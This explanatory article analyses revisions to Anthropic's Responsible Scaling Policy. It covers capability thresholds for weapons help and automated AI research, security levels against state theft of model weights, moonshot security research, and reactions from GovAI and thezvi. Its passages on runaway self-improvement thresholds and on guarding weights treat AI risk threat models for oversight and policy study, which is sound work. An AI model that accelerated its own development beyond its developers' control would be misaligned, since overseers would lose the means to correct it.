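Under version 3.0, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make novel weapons. Since version 3.3, in May, it has asked whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. The weapon's consequences now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than far worse. thezvi accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

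In version 3.0, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research and further acceleration is likely.

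In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has not been crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same or slows. For example, if new ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, a model that brought it back to the old speed would not cross the threshold.

This makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, which is how Anthropic explains the threshold, but less sense as a trigger for security. A state that stole the model in this example could double the speed of its own research compared with working without such tools, so it would have a strong reason to steal it. Anthropic's policy would not recommend SL4 unless the model also met the test for replacing staff or crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

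Anthropic has still promised to do more in two circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is the only developer that has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary. In either case, state-level security could become a requirement. But both promises depend on Anthropic's judgement of what secretive rivals are doing, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell.

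A third promise is easier to trigger. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This could help cheap protections spread quickly. It is less likely to lead to airgapped data centres, because Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up.

### The moonshot projects

Anthropic's plan for defending against state attackers consists mainly of research. In both versions of the policy, it promises to pay for large research projects, which it calls "moonshot R&D for security", and to see them through. Their purpose is to find bold, perhaps unorthodox, methods of protecting models better than any company has so far, even from the attackers with the most resources.

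That is a higher aim than SL4, because the best-resourced attackers are RAND's OC5, which only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic is therefore promising to look for stronger protection than it recommends to the industry, but it isn't promising to deploy either level. It could complete the research in good faith and still find that an idea doesn't work.

The policy includes the projects in its plan for highly capable models. Anthropic has tied them to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it sets goals, grades its own progress and reports what it has missed. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it can't reach it. The output checks and isolated environments it reported in the roadmap in October 2026 would make theft harder for states as well as criminal gangs, and they are more concrete than anything Anthropic published about ASL-4.

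### Reactions to the change

GovAI concluded that version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's future security commitments but not its existing protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not match it, but now starts from a lower standard, which it raises if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

A footnote in the old standard had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's authors were less troubled by the change than some others were, both because of this footnote and because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still saw a drawback. A company that stopped work because it could not keep state attackers out would have sent governments a convincing signal that the risk was serious. Governments can more easily ignore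 a report of high risk if the company keeps working.

They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's might now cite its example to weaken their own promises without adding transparency.

Anthropic's main defence is that AI safety is a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused to build data centres that could withstand state attackers and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also stressed the effort ASL-3 had taken and said that standards such as SL5 were not currently possible, according to GovAI. He saw little prospect of sufficient regulation.

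The point about SL5 is consistent with RAND's view, but it doesn't explain the loss of ASL-4, which GovAI equates with SL4. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, so for that level Anthropic has to rely on the argument about competition and cost.

Researchers at GovAI became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The old rules, they noted, had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force it to pause. They also found the roadmap's specific goals easier to check than the undefined ASL-4. But they thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing or spending on those goals. Such a minimum would be especially useful for the moonshot projects, because outsiders could see whether Anthropic was making a serious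 attempt even if the research failed.

thezvi is more sceptical about promises of this kind. After reading the August report, thezvi expected Anthropic and other leading companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crossed it but seemed harmless. thezvi also expected them to act on a model that was obviously dangerous even if it had not technically crossed the line, and thought their decisions about releases had been good so far. If this is right, what Anthropic does about states will depend more on its leaders' judgement at the time than on the wording of the policy.

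### Anthropic's statement of August 2026

Anthropic addressed this question in an appendix to the August report. According to ai.rud.is, the company wrote that ASL-3 does not cover nation-states that use novel chains of zero-days, and that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, currently provides that level of protection. Anthropic can speak with authority about its own systems but presumably knows much less about its competitors' defences. Its claim about them does agree with the rating of about SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

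The three trends that Anthropic thinks make the weights harder to protect matter more when the attacker is a state. A criminal gang may never find the weakest of Anthropic's computing providers, but a state has the resources to study all of them. A state can also use improving AI models against defences that lag behind. And a state's AI laboratories have more reason to want the weights as Anthropic closes the easier ways to use or copy its models.

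This last trend is partly a result of Anthropic's success. Anthropic now verifies customers more strictly and plans to limit arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. It also makes it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers, for example by summarising Claude's reasoning before customers see it and by having a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between uses of its tools. A foreign laboratory that can no longer learn enough from Claude's answers has more reason to ask its government's hackers for the weights.

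Anthropic does not conclude that it should keep these easier routes open. That would be an odd conclusion, since the routes already give people unsafe access to its models.

Anthropic can defend itself against the charge of unusual carelessness by saying that nobody meets the bar, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Its current policy requires it to address that question separately. Each Risk Report has to discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether Anthropic believes it meets the matching recommendation. If Model 2 or a successor crossed the research threshold while the company's security was still short of SL4, Anthropic would have to publicly explain why it was continuing. If a major part of its explanation was that other developers' models were just as dangerous, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could no longer approve the report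 without the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
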